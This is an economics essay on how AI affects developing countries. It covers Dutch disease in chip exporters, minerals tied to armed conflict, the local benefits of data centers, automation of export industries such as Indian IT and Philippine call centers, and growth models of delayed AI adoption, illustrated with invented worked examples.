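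The surplus is also the best reason to doubt that Taiwan has a serious case. The spending effect requires people to spend the money at home, but a country with a surplus spends less than it earns and saves the difference abroad. Harding and Venables found that resource exporters saved abroad only about 3 cents of each extra dollar, so Taiwan differs greatly from most of them. Financial News reports that South Koreans are also putting much of their surplus into foreign shares. Norway does something similar through its oil fund.

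Saving abroad also has drawbacks. The Economist argued in November 2025 that Taiwan keeps its currency weak to help exporters, which reduces what people can buy and drives up house prices. It called this "Formosan flu". Taiwan's central bank replied, in its *Statement Regarding The Economist's Piece "The Hidden Risks in Taiwan's Boom"*, that supply and demand determine the exchange rate. A weak currency is close to the opposite of Dutch disease, because it protects factories at the expense of consumers.

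Chipmaking is a form of manufacturing, and its engineers learn a great deal. If workers move from machine tools to chips, Taiwan may gain more learning than it loses, as Norway did when its shipyards took on work for the oil industry. But Aldasoro and colleagues find that much of the recent growth in AI-related exports reflects higher prices, and in Norway higher oil prices alone did not lead to learning in other industries.

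Both countries are more vulnerable to a sudden fall in AI spending. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found the same danger in countries with volatile resource income. This vulnerability would exist even if the chip boom had not hurt other manufacturers.

### Countries that only buy AI

A country that only buys AI has to pay for it in foreign currency. Suppose the country in the worked example spends 100 a year on foreign AI instead of receiving a windfall. If it pays by exporting 100 more, it needs 10 more factory workers, and factory productivity then grows by 4.1 percent a year instead of 4 percent. Buying AI therefore has the opposite effect to Dutch disease.

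*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing country that imports AI, which adds to its foreign debt unless exports cover the bill. The bill can grow even as AI gets cheaper. If the price halves and use triples, the country pays 50 percent more.

The main exception is a country like Country B, which saves foreign currency by replacing more expensive imported services with AI. Spending those savings at home could cause the mild Dutch disease described earlier, though the cheaper services also help its factories.

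Factories and call centers in a country that buys AI could still lose business because foreign customers automate the work. The cause would then be weaker demand for the country's exports rather than too much foreign income.

### Cobalt, tantalum and rare earths

The DRC mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. Most cobalt goes into batteries, especially for electric cars and phones, so the AI industry is a minor customer. AI probably affects the DRC more through demand for copper, which data centres use in their wiring and which comes from many of the same mines.

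Volatile prices and fighting are more immediate dangers to the DRC than Dutch disease, because the country has few export factories that Dutch disease could shrink. After a glut drove down the price of cobalt, the government suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. A large producer can raise prices this way, but the government and miners lose income while the metal stays in the country.

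The link with war is clearer for tantalum, which manufacturers use in small electronic components, including some in servers. In 2024 the M23 rebel group seized the area around Rubaya, in the eastern DRC, which produces a large share of the world's tantalum ore. United Nations experts estimated that the rebels were collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. This money helps pay for the war, though the ore did not start it and the war also has ethnic and regional causes.

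Myanmar is a major source of dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths that help the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and robots keep their strength at high temperatures. The campaign group Global Witness reported that Myanmar's rare earth exports to China were worth $1.4 billion in 2023. Many of the mines are in a part of Kachin State that a militia allied with the army controlled until the Kachin Independence Army captured it in October 2024.

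In both countries the ordinary resource curse would exist without AI. Armed groups can tax a mine whether its metal ends up in a car or a server. AI adds to the demand and could raise the rents these groups fight over, but most of the trade in cobalt and rare earths would continue if AI companies stopped buying.

### Data centers

Rebels would gain little by capturing a data centre, since it is useless without power, customers and technicians. The bigger concern is that a data centre may become an enclave, an industry that operates in a country but buys little there and passes few skills to local companies.

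Building a data center takes many more workers than running one. A July 2026 study by the consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would require R$25 billion of investment. It would create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones (*Data Centers*, 2026). That is about R$13 million, or more than $2 million, of investment for each permanent job.

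Even this may be optimistic, because a data center company helped pay for the study, and its method usually assumes that new projects don't take workers from other employers. *Data Centers* argues that permanent jobs are the wrong measure, because other businesses use the computing power. That is true, but those businesses can often rent computing power from another country.

Here is how little of the money might stay in the host country. Suppose a foreign company earns $1 billion a year from a 100-megawatt data center running at full power:

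| Invented yearly figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity, 876 million kilowatt-hours at 8 cents | $70 million |
| Wages for 300 staff at $20,000 | $6 million |
| Land and local taxes | $24 million |
| Total paid in the host country | $100 million |

The other $900 million pays for imported chips, foreign software and profit. The host country's real gain is much less than $100 million, because generating the electricity costs money. If the government attracts the company by selling it electricity for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour when it costs 8 cents to produce, the subsidy is $26 million a year, more than four times the wages.

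With so little money to spend, the host country is unlikely to get Dutch disease, but electricity can still be scarce. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1,000. At full power, the first stage would use about 6 percent of the roughly 14 billion kilowatt-hours Kenya generates a year, and the full project would use more than 60 percent. If the first stage created as many permanent jobs as the Brazilian estimate, it would employ 1,860 people in a country of more than 50 million.

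Kenya could build more power stations, and the data center might help pay for them as a large, steady customer. But if the data center opens before the new stations do, it will compete with households and factories for electricity. Factories usually employ many more people than data centers for the same amount of power.

The evidence from the United States is more encouraging. After a county gets its first large data center, private employment rises by 3.5 to 5 percent over five to six years, according to research summarized in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026). In a county with 50,000 private jobs, that would mean 1,750 to 2,500 more. Property taxes on data centers also fund a large share of some local budgets. But the benefits depend heavily on how developed the local economy already is and whether other data centers are nearby.

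Data centers may have lowered US electricity prices slightly. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity reduced average household prices by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. This is plausible where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. But the estimate relies on predicting data center capacity from the length of the highways planned for each state in 1947, and highways could affect electricity prices in other ways. Other research has found that data centers raise prices.

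These results may not apply to poorer countries, which might have to import the electricians, builders and equipment that an American county can supply. Those that import chips and servers also pay more for them during a boom. Aldasoro and colleagues find that export prices have fallen relative to import prices in countries with more AI infrastructure.

### Guizhou

One of the best-known attempts to develop a region with data centers is in Guizhou, a province in southwestern China that was long among the country's poorest. Huawei, Tencent and other companies came for its cool climate and cheap power. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that solar power in western China can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east.

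Officials describe the plan as a success. The Guizhou provincial government (2026) says that Gui'an, the district at its center, has attracted 27 major data centers and that it gained 22,300 permanent residents in 2025. A training program there has found work for more than 5,000 data specialists. Residents who spoke to AFP for *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) praised the new roads and jobs, although China tightly controls criticism of government policy.

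Guizhou province's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in China, according to research that the Taiwanese institute DSET shared with AFP. Its debts are among the highest of any province relative to revenue. DSET concludes that data centers bring heavy investment in land and equipment but do little for local incomes.

That conclusion fits what is known about data centers, but the comparison does not prove it. Guizhou has about 38 million people and also borrowed heavily to build highways and bridges. Data centers are probably too small a part of its economy to explain either its fast growth or its slow wage growth. A better test would compare Gui'an with similar districts that did not get data centers.

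Other western regions may have done worse. In *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick describe a computing center outside one western city that had filled less than half its racks and was running its installed servers at less than 30 percent of capacity. The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. Chips and construction cost far more than power. By one estimate, electricity is only about 5 percent of the cost of a large AI data center over three years, so cheap power gives a remote region a smaller advantage than its officials may expect.

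A province that borrows to build data centres may never collect any rents from them, but it still has to repay the debt. A half-empty data centre is therefore more like a failed property development than an oil field, which produces rents that the state has to decide how to use.

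## Export industries that poor countries could lose to automation

Few poor countries will earn much from chips or data centers, but many more earn money by sewing clothes, assembling electronics or answering phones for customers in rich countries. They could lose that income if those customers use machines instead.

### Why exporting has helped countries catch up

Exports pay for imports, including the machines a country needs for its next industry. They also let companies outgrow a poor home market. A shoe factory may soon run out of local people who can afford its shoes, but it can keep growing for decades if it sells to Americans. Foreign retailers reject badly made goods and switch suppliers to save a few cents, so exporters have to learn quickly.

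Manufacturing suits this strategy better than most industries. In *Premature deindustrialization* (2016), the economist Dani Rodrik points out that manufacturing employs many unskilled workers, unlike mining or finance, and can expand even while the rest of the economy stagnates. Productivity in formal factories also tends to catch up with rich-country levels, even where other conditions are poor.

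Countries usually start with garments, because a sewing factory needs little capital or training. South Korea exported textiles in the 1960s, moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and built an electronics industry in the 1980s. Cheng adds that the profits from each stage helped pay for the next.

### Premature deindustrialization

As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in manufacturing first rises and then falls. In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2015) used data on 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012 and found that the fall now starts at much lower incomes. In Western European countries such as Britain and Sweden, the share peaked at an income of around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700.

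Rodrik identified these peaks by eye, but his regressions show the same trend. Since 1990, manufacturing employment has peaked at about a third of the income level it did before. After 2000, the share of workers in manufacturing was on average 11.7 percentage points lower than in the 1950s for countries with the same income and population.

In rich countries, better machines explain much of the decline in factory jobs. Factories became more productive and their goods got cheaper, but people did not buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers busy. This explanation does not work for a small country that sells at world prices, because its factories can sell as much as they can make. If they become more productive, they should hire more people.

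In Rodrik's model of a small country, manufacturing's share of jobs rises or falls according to the sign of

change in the world price of manufactured goods + productivity growth in manufacturing - productivity growth in the rest of the economy

where the price is relative to other goods. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in a country's factories and 1 percent elsewhere. If the world price of manufactured goods falls by 3 percent a year, the total is -1, and the factories lose workers even though they are improving faster than everything else. Rodrik describes such countries as having "imported" deindustrialization from abroad.

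Asia mostly avoided losing factory jobs, and Latin America fared worst. Countries that were already strong exporters of manufactured goods lost fewer of these jobs than others. Up to 2012, then, exporting still worked for countries that were good at it, and many of the losses fell on countries that had to compete with them.

Researchers disagree about how much premature deindustrialization matters. A World Bank paper with the same title, *Premature Deindustrialization* (2022), uses a different definition, finds only ten episodes and estimates that they cost less than 1 percent of consumption. *A Technology-Gap Model of 'Premature' Deindustrialization* attributes it to how late countries adopt new technology. If late adoption is the main cause, getting technology sooner would help.

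### How automation abroad can make a country poorer

Rodrik's data end before modern AI, but AI could have the same effect. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a poor country that owns no capital and exports simple goods made by unskilled workers. Rich countries combine these goods with capital, which here includes skills, to produce

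Y = K^α × L^(1-α)

where Y is world output, K is capital, L is the world's unskilled labor and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Each worker in the poor country earns

w = (1-α) × Y/L

This wage is also the country's terms of trade, meaning the price of what it exports relative to the price of what it imports.

Automation raises α. World output grows, which raises the wage, but a smaller share of it goes to labor, which lowers the wage. The second effect is larger if K/L, the amount of capital per worker, is below e^(1/(1-α)). When α is 0.4, this threshold is about 5.3. Here is what happens if α rises from 0.4 to 0.5:

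| Capital per worker (invented) | Change in world output | Change in the poor country's income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7% | -11% |
| 10 | +26% | +5% |

The poor country in the first row loses a ninth of its income without using any of the new technology. Its government cannot make up the loss by taxing the winners, because they live abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz see this as the main difference from automation within one country.

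Such a loss is possible in the model, but that doesn't mean it is likely. The model's units of capital are arbitrary, so nobody can look up which row describes the real world. The loss may also be temporary. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, which raises wages again. In the version with only capital and labor, workers end up better off in the long run if interest rates return to their old level. They can lose permanently if something else is scarce, such as land or minerals, because its owners may take the gains.

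Automation can also bring factories back to rich countries, which economists call reshoring. Cheng compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. Suppose a jacket takes a tenth of a day to sew by hand, and a machine that costs 50 cents per jacket does nine-tenths of the work:

| Invented cost per jacket | Labor | Machine | Shipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by hand | $15.00 | 0 | 0 | $15.00 |
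| Poor country, by hand | $0.30 | 0 | $2.00 | $2.30 |
| United States, with the machine | $1.50 | $0.50 | 0 | $2.00 |
| Poor country, with the machine | $0.03 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.53 |

The American factory is more competitive even though its workers still earn 50 times as much. Buying the machine does not help the poor country compete, because the machine costs 50 cents and saves only 27 cents of labor there.

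### Robots and returning factories

Tshilidzi Marwala, in UNU's *The Algorithm Divide*, says robots already let companies produce near their customers instead of in places like Bangladesh and Vietnam, but he gives no data. Cheng also expects AI to hurt factories in poor countries, but says it is too early for concrete evidence.

Older industrial robots provide some evidence that automation in rich countries can eliminate export jobs in poorer ones. Korinek and Stiglitz cite Marius Faber, who compared local labor markets in Mexico and found that those more exposed to competition from US robots lost jobs. The effect was largest for factory machine operators with little education. Mexico is a good place to look for this effect because so much of its industry supplies the United States.

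By contrast, Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that used more robots also bought more from poorer countries. Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found much the same for Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots. A company that automates one stage of production can cut its prices and sell more, so it needs more parts from abroad. This helps poor countries as long as companies do not automate the production of those parts too.

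Adidas tried reshoring by opening highly automated shoe factories in Germany and near Atlanta, but in 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Those suppliers already had material makers, mold makers and experienced staff nearby.

The Adidas case also suggests that if automation favors places that already have suppliers and capital, factories may stay in China and Vietnam instead of moving to poorer countries as wages rise. Cheng shares this worry. He reports that competitive garment factories are starting to need AI-guided cutting systems, and that some experts expect Bangladesh to lose up to 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years. That forecast is uncertain, since many earlier attempts to automate the sewing of soft cloth have failed.

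### Software services in India

Exported office work is easier to automate because clients already send and receive it over the internet. India's information technology (IT) industry earns about $315 billion a year, and its foreign clients now want a share of what AI saves. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian company, said clients were asking for the same work for 25 to 30 percent less (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*). A company whose prices fall by 25 percent has to do a third more work to earn the same amount. Executives also said some clients had stopped buying certain services and were using AI to do the work themselves.

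The total loss so far is much smaller than these discounts suggest. The bank Nomura estimates that AI-related price cuts will reduce the industry's revenue by 3 to 4 percent in the financial year that ends in March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). On revenue of $315 billion, that would be about $9 billion to $13 billion. Clients now save 25 to 40 percent when they renew contracts, but they typically saved 15 to 25 percent before AI. Companies have also replaced some of the lost revenue with new work.

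Nomura thinks the pressure could ease within two or three quarters, because most of the business has already gone through one round of price cuts. It also thinks fears that AI will make these companies obsolete are overstated, since businesses will still need help fitting AI into their systems. That may be right for the next year or two, but if the models keep improving, clients will have a reason to demand a second round of price cuts, and AI may eventually do the work of fitting it into their systems too.

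Revenue at the four largest companies grew by 1 to 3 percent in the April to June quarter, while revenue at two mid-sized companies, Persistent and Coforge, grew by 16 percent and by a third. In the following quarter, growth compared with the previous quarter ranged from zero at Wipro to 2.3 percent at HCLTech, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

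Hiring at India's five largest IT companies may not have improved in 2026. They added 16,055 employees between April and September, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026). But the 2025 figure was low mainly because of layoffs at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which Das puts at nearly 20,000 people and Ishwarbharath and colleagues put at more than 12,000. If all of them left in those six months, the 2025 figure without the layoffs would have been between 15,000 and 23,000. One analyst expects this year's total to be the lowest in a decade.

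A former finance chief of Infosys said that Indian companies no longer need large numbers of entry-level programmers, but these companies are still hiring them. Recent graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of net new hires, and TCS expects to take on 25,000.

### Call centers in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, J.C. Punongbayan writes in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). Contact centers and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

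But employment growth has slowed from 8.2 percent in 2023 to about 4 percent in 2025, and the industry association forecasts 3.6 percent for 2026 (Ammachchi 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). The association has also dropped its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. Punongbayan points out that this target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, so it may simply have been too ambitious.

The new forecast has a fast and a slow scenario, which Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes:

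| | 2025 | 2028, slow | 2028, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker is almost the same in both scenarios, so whether the industry gains 250,000 jobs or loses 40,000 depends almost entirely on how much work foreign clients buy rather than on how productive Filipino workers become.

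Employment totals can also include people who have no work, because Philippine companies may put employees on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call center workers. Former employees said that a client, Verizon, had ended its contract, so AI may not have been the reason. American politicians are also trying to discourage companies from using foreign call centers, which could reduce hiring even if AI had no effect.

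These figures rule out a sudden collapse up to late 2026. They cannot show how many people the industry would have hired without AI, and they are little help in predicting what will happen once AI can handle most calls alone. So far, AI has often helped workers. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support staff resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, with the largest gains for beginners. At that rate, a call center needs 13 percent fewer people to do the same work, so it can keep all its staff busy only if clients buy more support.

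### Other ways to grow

The loss of service exports would matter less if few countries could have grown this way anyway. Tadepalli thinks growth through service exports is "dead" but was always overrated, because India's success did not mean that other countries could follow. Rodrik noted in 2015 that IT and finance require too much skill to employ most workers in poor countries. Even in the Philippines, outsourcing employs only about 4 percent of workers.

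Still, 4 percent of workers can earn a lot of foreign currency, and their wages support shops and builders. Some countries are also counting on joining the industry. Kenya hopes to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years, according to Cheng, and countries like it could lose that opportunity to automation without recording any layoffs.

Factory work will probably last longer, because machines still handle cloth, wires and unfamiliar objects worse than they handle text. This gives garment exporters more time, but perhaps not enough. South Korea took about three decades to go from textiles to electronics. At that pace, a country that opens its first garment factories now would need factory work to last into the 2050s.

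AI could also create exporters. A small company in Ghana could use it to write in a customer's language, prepare documents for foreign regulators or produce software that once needed a large team. The Indian company Persistent says that AI helps it win bigger contracts, and Indian executives say that a huge workforce is no longer much of an advantage. But Persistent is an established company, and some of its new business probably comes from larger Indian rivals, which does not increase India's exports.

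Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that better machine translation on eBay raised American sellers' exports to Latin America by about 11 percent, so tools that lower barriers to trade do not necessarily favor poor countries. A new exporter also has to offer something that customers could not get by using the same AI themselves, such as knowledge of a local market or a person who takes responsibility for mistakes.

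Rodrik has since proposed that countries rely more on services for their own people, such as transportation and retail. AI cannot drive a bus or stock a shelf over the internet, so foreign competitors are less of a threat. Tadepalli objects that these services depend on manufacturing, because truckers and shopkeepers need goods to transport and sell.

That objection is too strong as stated, since trucks can carry farm products and shops can sell imports. But a country has to pay for imports with exports. Local services such as bus rides in Nairobi can employ people who would otherwise have worked in factories, but they cannot replace the foreign income. Tourism can, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* recommends it, along with healthcare and more productive farming. But not every country can attract enough tourists,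 and neither tourism nor healthcare has yet made a large poor country rich.

### Whose use of AI does the damage

Nearly all the harm described here comes from AI that other countries use, so it is not evidence that cheap access to AI is a curse. Banning AI at home would not bring back a contract that an American phone company had ended in order to use a chatbot, and it would leave the country's hospitals, farms and remaining exporters without AI.

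Access to AI can still put some workers out of a job. A call center in Manila that adopts AI may dismiss some of its agents, and they would be right to blame the software. But if the call center refused to use it, a competitor in India could offer a lower price and take the whole contract.

Access to AI could hurt an exporting country as a whole. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1958 that a country can become poorer by getting better at producing its main export, if the extra supply lowers the price enough. Suppose a country sells 100 million hours of programming a year at $20 an hour and earns $2 billion. AI then lets the same programmers do what used to take 150 million hours, but they can sell it all only by cutting the price to $12 for what used to be an hour's work. They now earn $1.8 billion for the same effort.

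India sells enough software services for this to be possible. But withholding AI from India would protect the $20 price only if its clients and foreign competitors also went without AI. If those clients and competitors used AI and the price fell to $12, India's programmers would still have only 100 million hours to sell and would earn $1.2 billion.

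## What growth and trade models predict for countries that buy AI

A country can lose foreign customers to AI and still gain from using it in its own clinics, farms and offices. Economic models that weigh these effects differ on whether AI narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, and a few predict that poor countries will lose income outright.

### How much a country gains from more intelligence

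Björkegren frames the question in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The term refers to how much an economy improves when it gets a bit better at generating ideas, processing data and applying knowledge.

The returns to AI are low where something else is scarce. AI can warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs only if it has a record of what the patient already takes, and only 5 percent of doctors in a 2024 survey in Bangladesh kept digital patient records. Power cuts also lower the returns. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists would help small farms much, because farmers face other constraints.

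Skilled workers also make up less than 10 percent of the workforce in poorer countries, against 41 percent in high-income countries. Companies in rich countries mostly use AI by having existing staff work with it. If AI lets each skilled worker do 50 percent more, a rich country gains the equivalent of about 20 extra skilled workers for every 100 people employed, and a poor country gains at most five.

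AI that works alone could reverse this. The owner of a small factory could ask it for a complete marketing plan, which would once have taken a team. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so a machine that could do much of a doctor's work would add more in Kenya. But Björkegren expects that experts will still need to supervise such systems, and thinks only wealthier developing countries such as Brazil and India may have enough experts.

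Wages are mixed evidence of how valuable skills are in poor countries. A college education raises pay slightly more there than in rich countries, but some graduates work for foreign clients, and others could earn more by emigrating. Their wages therefore partly reflect what foreigners will pay for skilled work.

Data on who uses AI fit Björkegren's account. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) compares how much of each country's work people could hand over to AI with the country's use of Anthropic's models. Across 101 countries the correlation is 0.86, and middle-income countries use the models no less than their mix of jobs would suggest. The study relied on Anthropic's models to rate the jobs, which may have inflated the correlation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that income and the share of white-collar workers account for national differences in AI use, and that a separate measure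 of exposure to AI adds almost nothing to the explanation.

Much of the work that poor countries could automate does not require AI. According to *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), AI plays a significant part in about 35 percent of automatable tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. In low-income countries, ordinary software that follows fixed rules could handle more than half of automatable tasks.

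The World Bank estimates that AI could make workers much more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income ones. It puts only 4.5 percent of jobs in the poorer group at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in the richer one, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). *Global Automation Atlas* finds instead that in poorer countries AI would mostly replace labor. The findings may differ partly because the World Bank counts jobs and the atlas counts tasks, and a job can survive after AI takes over some of its tasks.

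Scarce electricity and skills only partly determine whether growth from AI will spread to poorer countries, the question in Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren's *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026). AI also changes wages and prices around the world, including in countries that hardly use it.

### When AI replaces skilled workers

In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, countries export goods that rely on what they have in abundance. Germany has many engineers and exports machine tools, while Bangladesh has many workers with little formal education and exports clothes. Because these goods sell at the same price everywhere, the model predicts that trade will equalize pay for the same kind of work in all countries. Pay is in fact far from equal, but the model makes the effects of AI easy to follow.

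Imagine a world with 20 workers in a rich North and 80 in a poorer South. Each region has eight skilled workers, which is 40 percent of the North's workforce and 10 percent of the South's. Together they produce

Y = k × S^0.4 × U^0.6

where Y is world output, S is skilled work, U is other work and k is a constant. With these numbers, a skilled worker earns 3.5 times as much as an unskilled one. If unskilled workers earn 10, skilled workers earn 35, and average income is 20 in the North and 12.5 in the South.

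If AI now does the work of 40 skilled people, skilled work becomes plentiful and its pay falls from 35 to 16.5. Unskilled workers have more skilled work to complement, so their pay rises from 10 to 16.5, and wages in the two regions become equal.

But AI also earns money for its owners. They can charge 16.5 for each unit of its work, and if it costs them 5 to supply, they collect 460 in rents. Suppose people in the North own 95 percent of the AI:

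| Invented figures, average per worker | North | South | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | 20.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Wages with AI | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Wages and AI rents | 38.4 | 16.8 | 2.3 |
| Income if AI sells at cost | 36.6 | 36.6 | 1.0 |

Wages converge but incomes diverge. The South is still about a third richer than it was before AI.

To stop the gap from widening in this example, where rents are 22 percent of world income, the South would have to own about 41 percent of the AI. If rents grew to 64 percent of income and wages stayed equal, it would have to own two-thirds. The required share is high because four-fifths of the workers live in the South, so its rents are divided among many more people.

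In the last row of the table, competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost of 5. The world then uses 12 times as much AI, the rents disappear, and everyone earns 36.6. This is much better for the South than owning a modest share of a profitable AI industry. But suppliers must be able to expand, and a shortage of chips could prevent that.

The wage result depends on AI replacing skilled people. If AI instead doubled what each skilled person could do, all incomes in the example would rise by 32 percent and the North would remain 1.6 times as rich as the South. If skilled and unskilled work were also easier to substitute for each other, skilled workers would gain more and the gap would grow. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, where automation reduces unskilled labor's share of income, poor countries can end up worse off than before.

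By a rough estimate, skills also explain only about half of the income gap between countries. A mechanic in Malawi earns less than one in Germany partly because of power cuts, bad roads and a lack of equipment, and equalizing the pay for skilled and unskilled work would not fix these problems.

### When poor countries automate later

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is more concerned with how long AI takes to reach poor countries. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. A company gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Total output is

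Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1-f))^(1-f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity.

Today a factory that doubles its robots but not its staff does not double its output, because it runs short of people for the remaining tasks. As f gets closer to 1, this limit fades, and machines can produce more machines without waiting for workers. If machines do everything, the economy's growth rate is

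g = s × q - δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, q is the yearly output from each unit of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Latham-Proença takes his growth rate from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their scenario, people invest 56 percent of output, q is 0.5 and 10 percent of machines wear out each year, so the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

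In his central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 percent to 18 percent over 15 years. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. He calculates the delay as

D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years it takes for the cost of machines to halve, and R measures how much less favorable the cost of machines relative to labor is in the poor country. If machines are ten times less attractive there and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

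In one of his examples, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It is worth buying in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would become worth buying in Lilongwe after about 14 years. The difference in labor cost per unit of output is smaller than the difference in wages, because workers in poor countries tend to produce less. Expensive loans and unreliable electricity lengthen the delay.

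Latham-Proença bases the ten years partly on a study by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and cellphones took about eight years longer. Even after a technology arrived, people in non-Western countries used it on average 47 percent as intensively as people in Western countries.

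A ten-year delay is plausible for robots and factories but probably too long for AI that people use over the internet. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of at least five a year. At that rate, Latham-Proença's formula gives a delay of about 17 months for a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage. Clinics without digital records would still take longer, because cheaper AI does not digitize their files.

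### What a ten-year delay costs

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) presents the model's main result. After 25 years, the delay leaves average income in developing countries at about a fifth of what it would have been. The comparison is with a world in which these countries get the full benefits of AI immediately, so it does not mean that AI makes them poorer. The same equations also give their income without any AI:

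| Developing countries, excluding China | Average income after 25 years, starting from $4,200 |
|---|---|
| No AI | About $8,000 |
| AI arrives ten years late | About $22,000 |
| AI arrives immediately | About $108,000 |

With late AI, developing countries end up 2.8 times as rich as they would have been without it. They still fall much further behind the leading economies, because their income grows about fivefold while leading-economy income grows about 23-fold, which more than quadruples the ratio between the two.

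These numbers depend heavily on the 18 percent growth rate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, because companies adopt technology slowly, most work is physical, and people spend more on whatever remains scarce. If growth peaked at 5 percent, a country that adopted AI ten years late would still eventually have 26 percent less income than if it had adopted immediately, rather than 80 percent less.

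The assumption that poor countries eventually catch up in automation may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies such as electricity. Mali's income was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. If poor countries stopped after automating three-quarters of the work that people do now, their growth would level off about six percentage points below the leaders' growth, and the income gap would double about every 12 years.

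However, a very fast takeoff combined with a very long delay is hard to explain. Latham-Proença notes that both depend on how fast machine costs fall, and the faster they fall, the sooner machines become worth buying in poor countries. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would shrink from ten years to five.

### Dearer loans and a possible poverty trap

Latham-Proença's equations leave out trade and international lending. He discusses both in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026) and describes a poverty trap that he considers close to the worst case. In this trap, automated factories in rich countries take over export markets, so poor countries earn fewer dollars to buy machines with. Investors prefer the high returns in rich countries, which makes borrowing more expensive for poor ones. Companies in poor countries then invest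 less, produce less and have even less to invest the next year. Tadepalli also thinks paying for imported machines will be the most important barrier.

Economists say capital flows "uphill" when it moves from poor countries to rich ones. Suppose a company in Ghana borrows $100,000 for a robot that lasts ten years. At 10 percent interest, it pays about $16,300 a year. If the AI boom draws capital uphill and raises the rate to 14 percent, it pays about $19,200, or 18 percent more. The increase matters less if robot prices are falling quickly. If they halve every three years, the company can offset the higher interest by waiting less than nine months to buy.

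Higher interest rates do more damage to long-lived projects whose costs don't fall much. The same rise in rates adds 35 percent to the yearly payments on a 30-year loan for a power station. Robots and clinics need electricity, so the biggest effect of expensive loans may be a shortage of the things that make AI useful. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists electricity among the main constraints on adoption.

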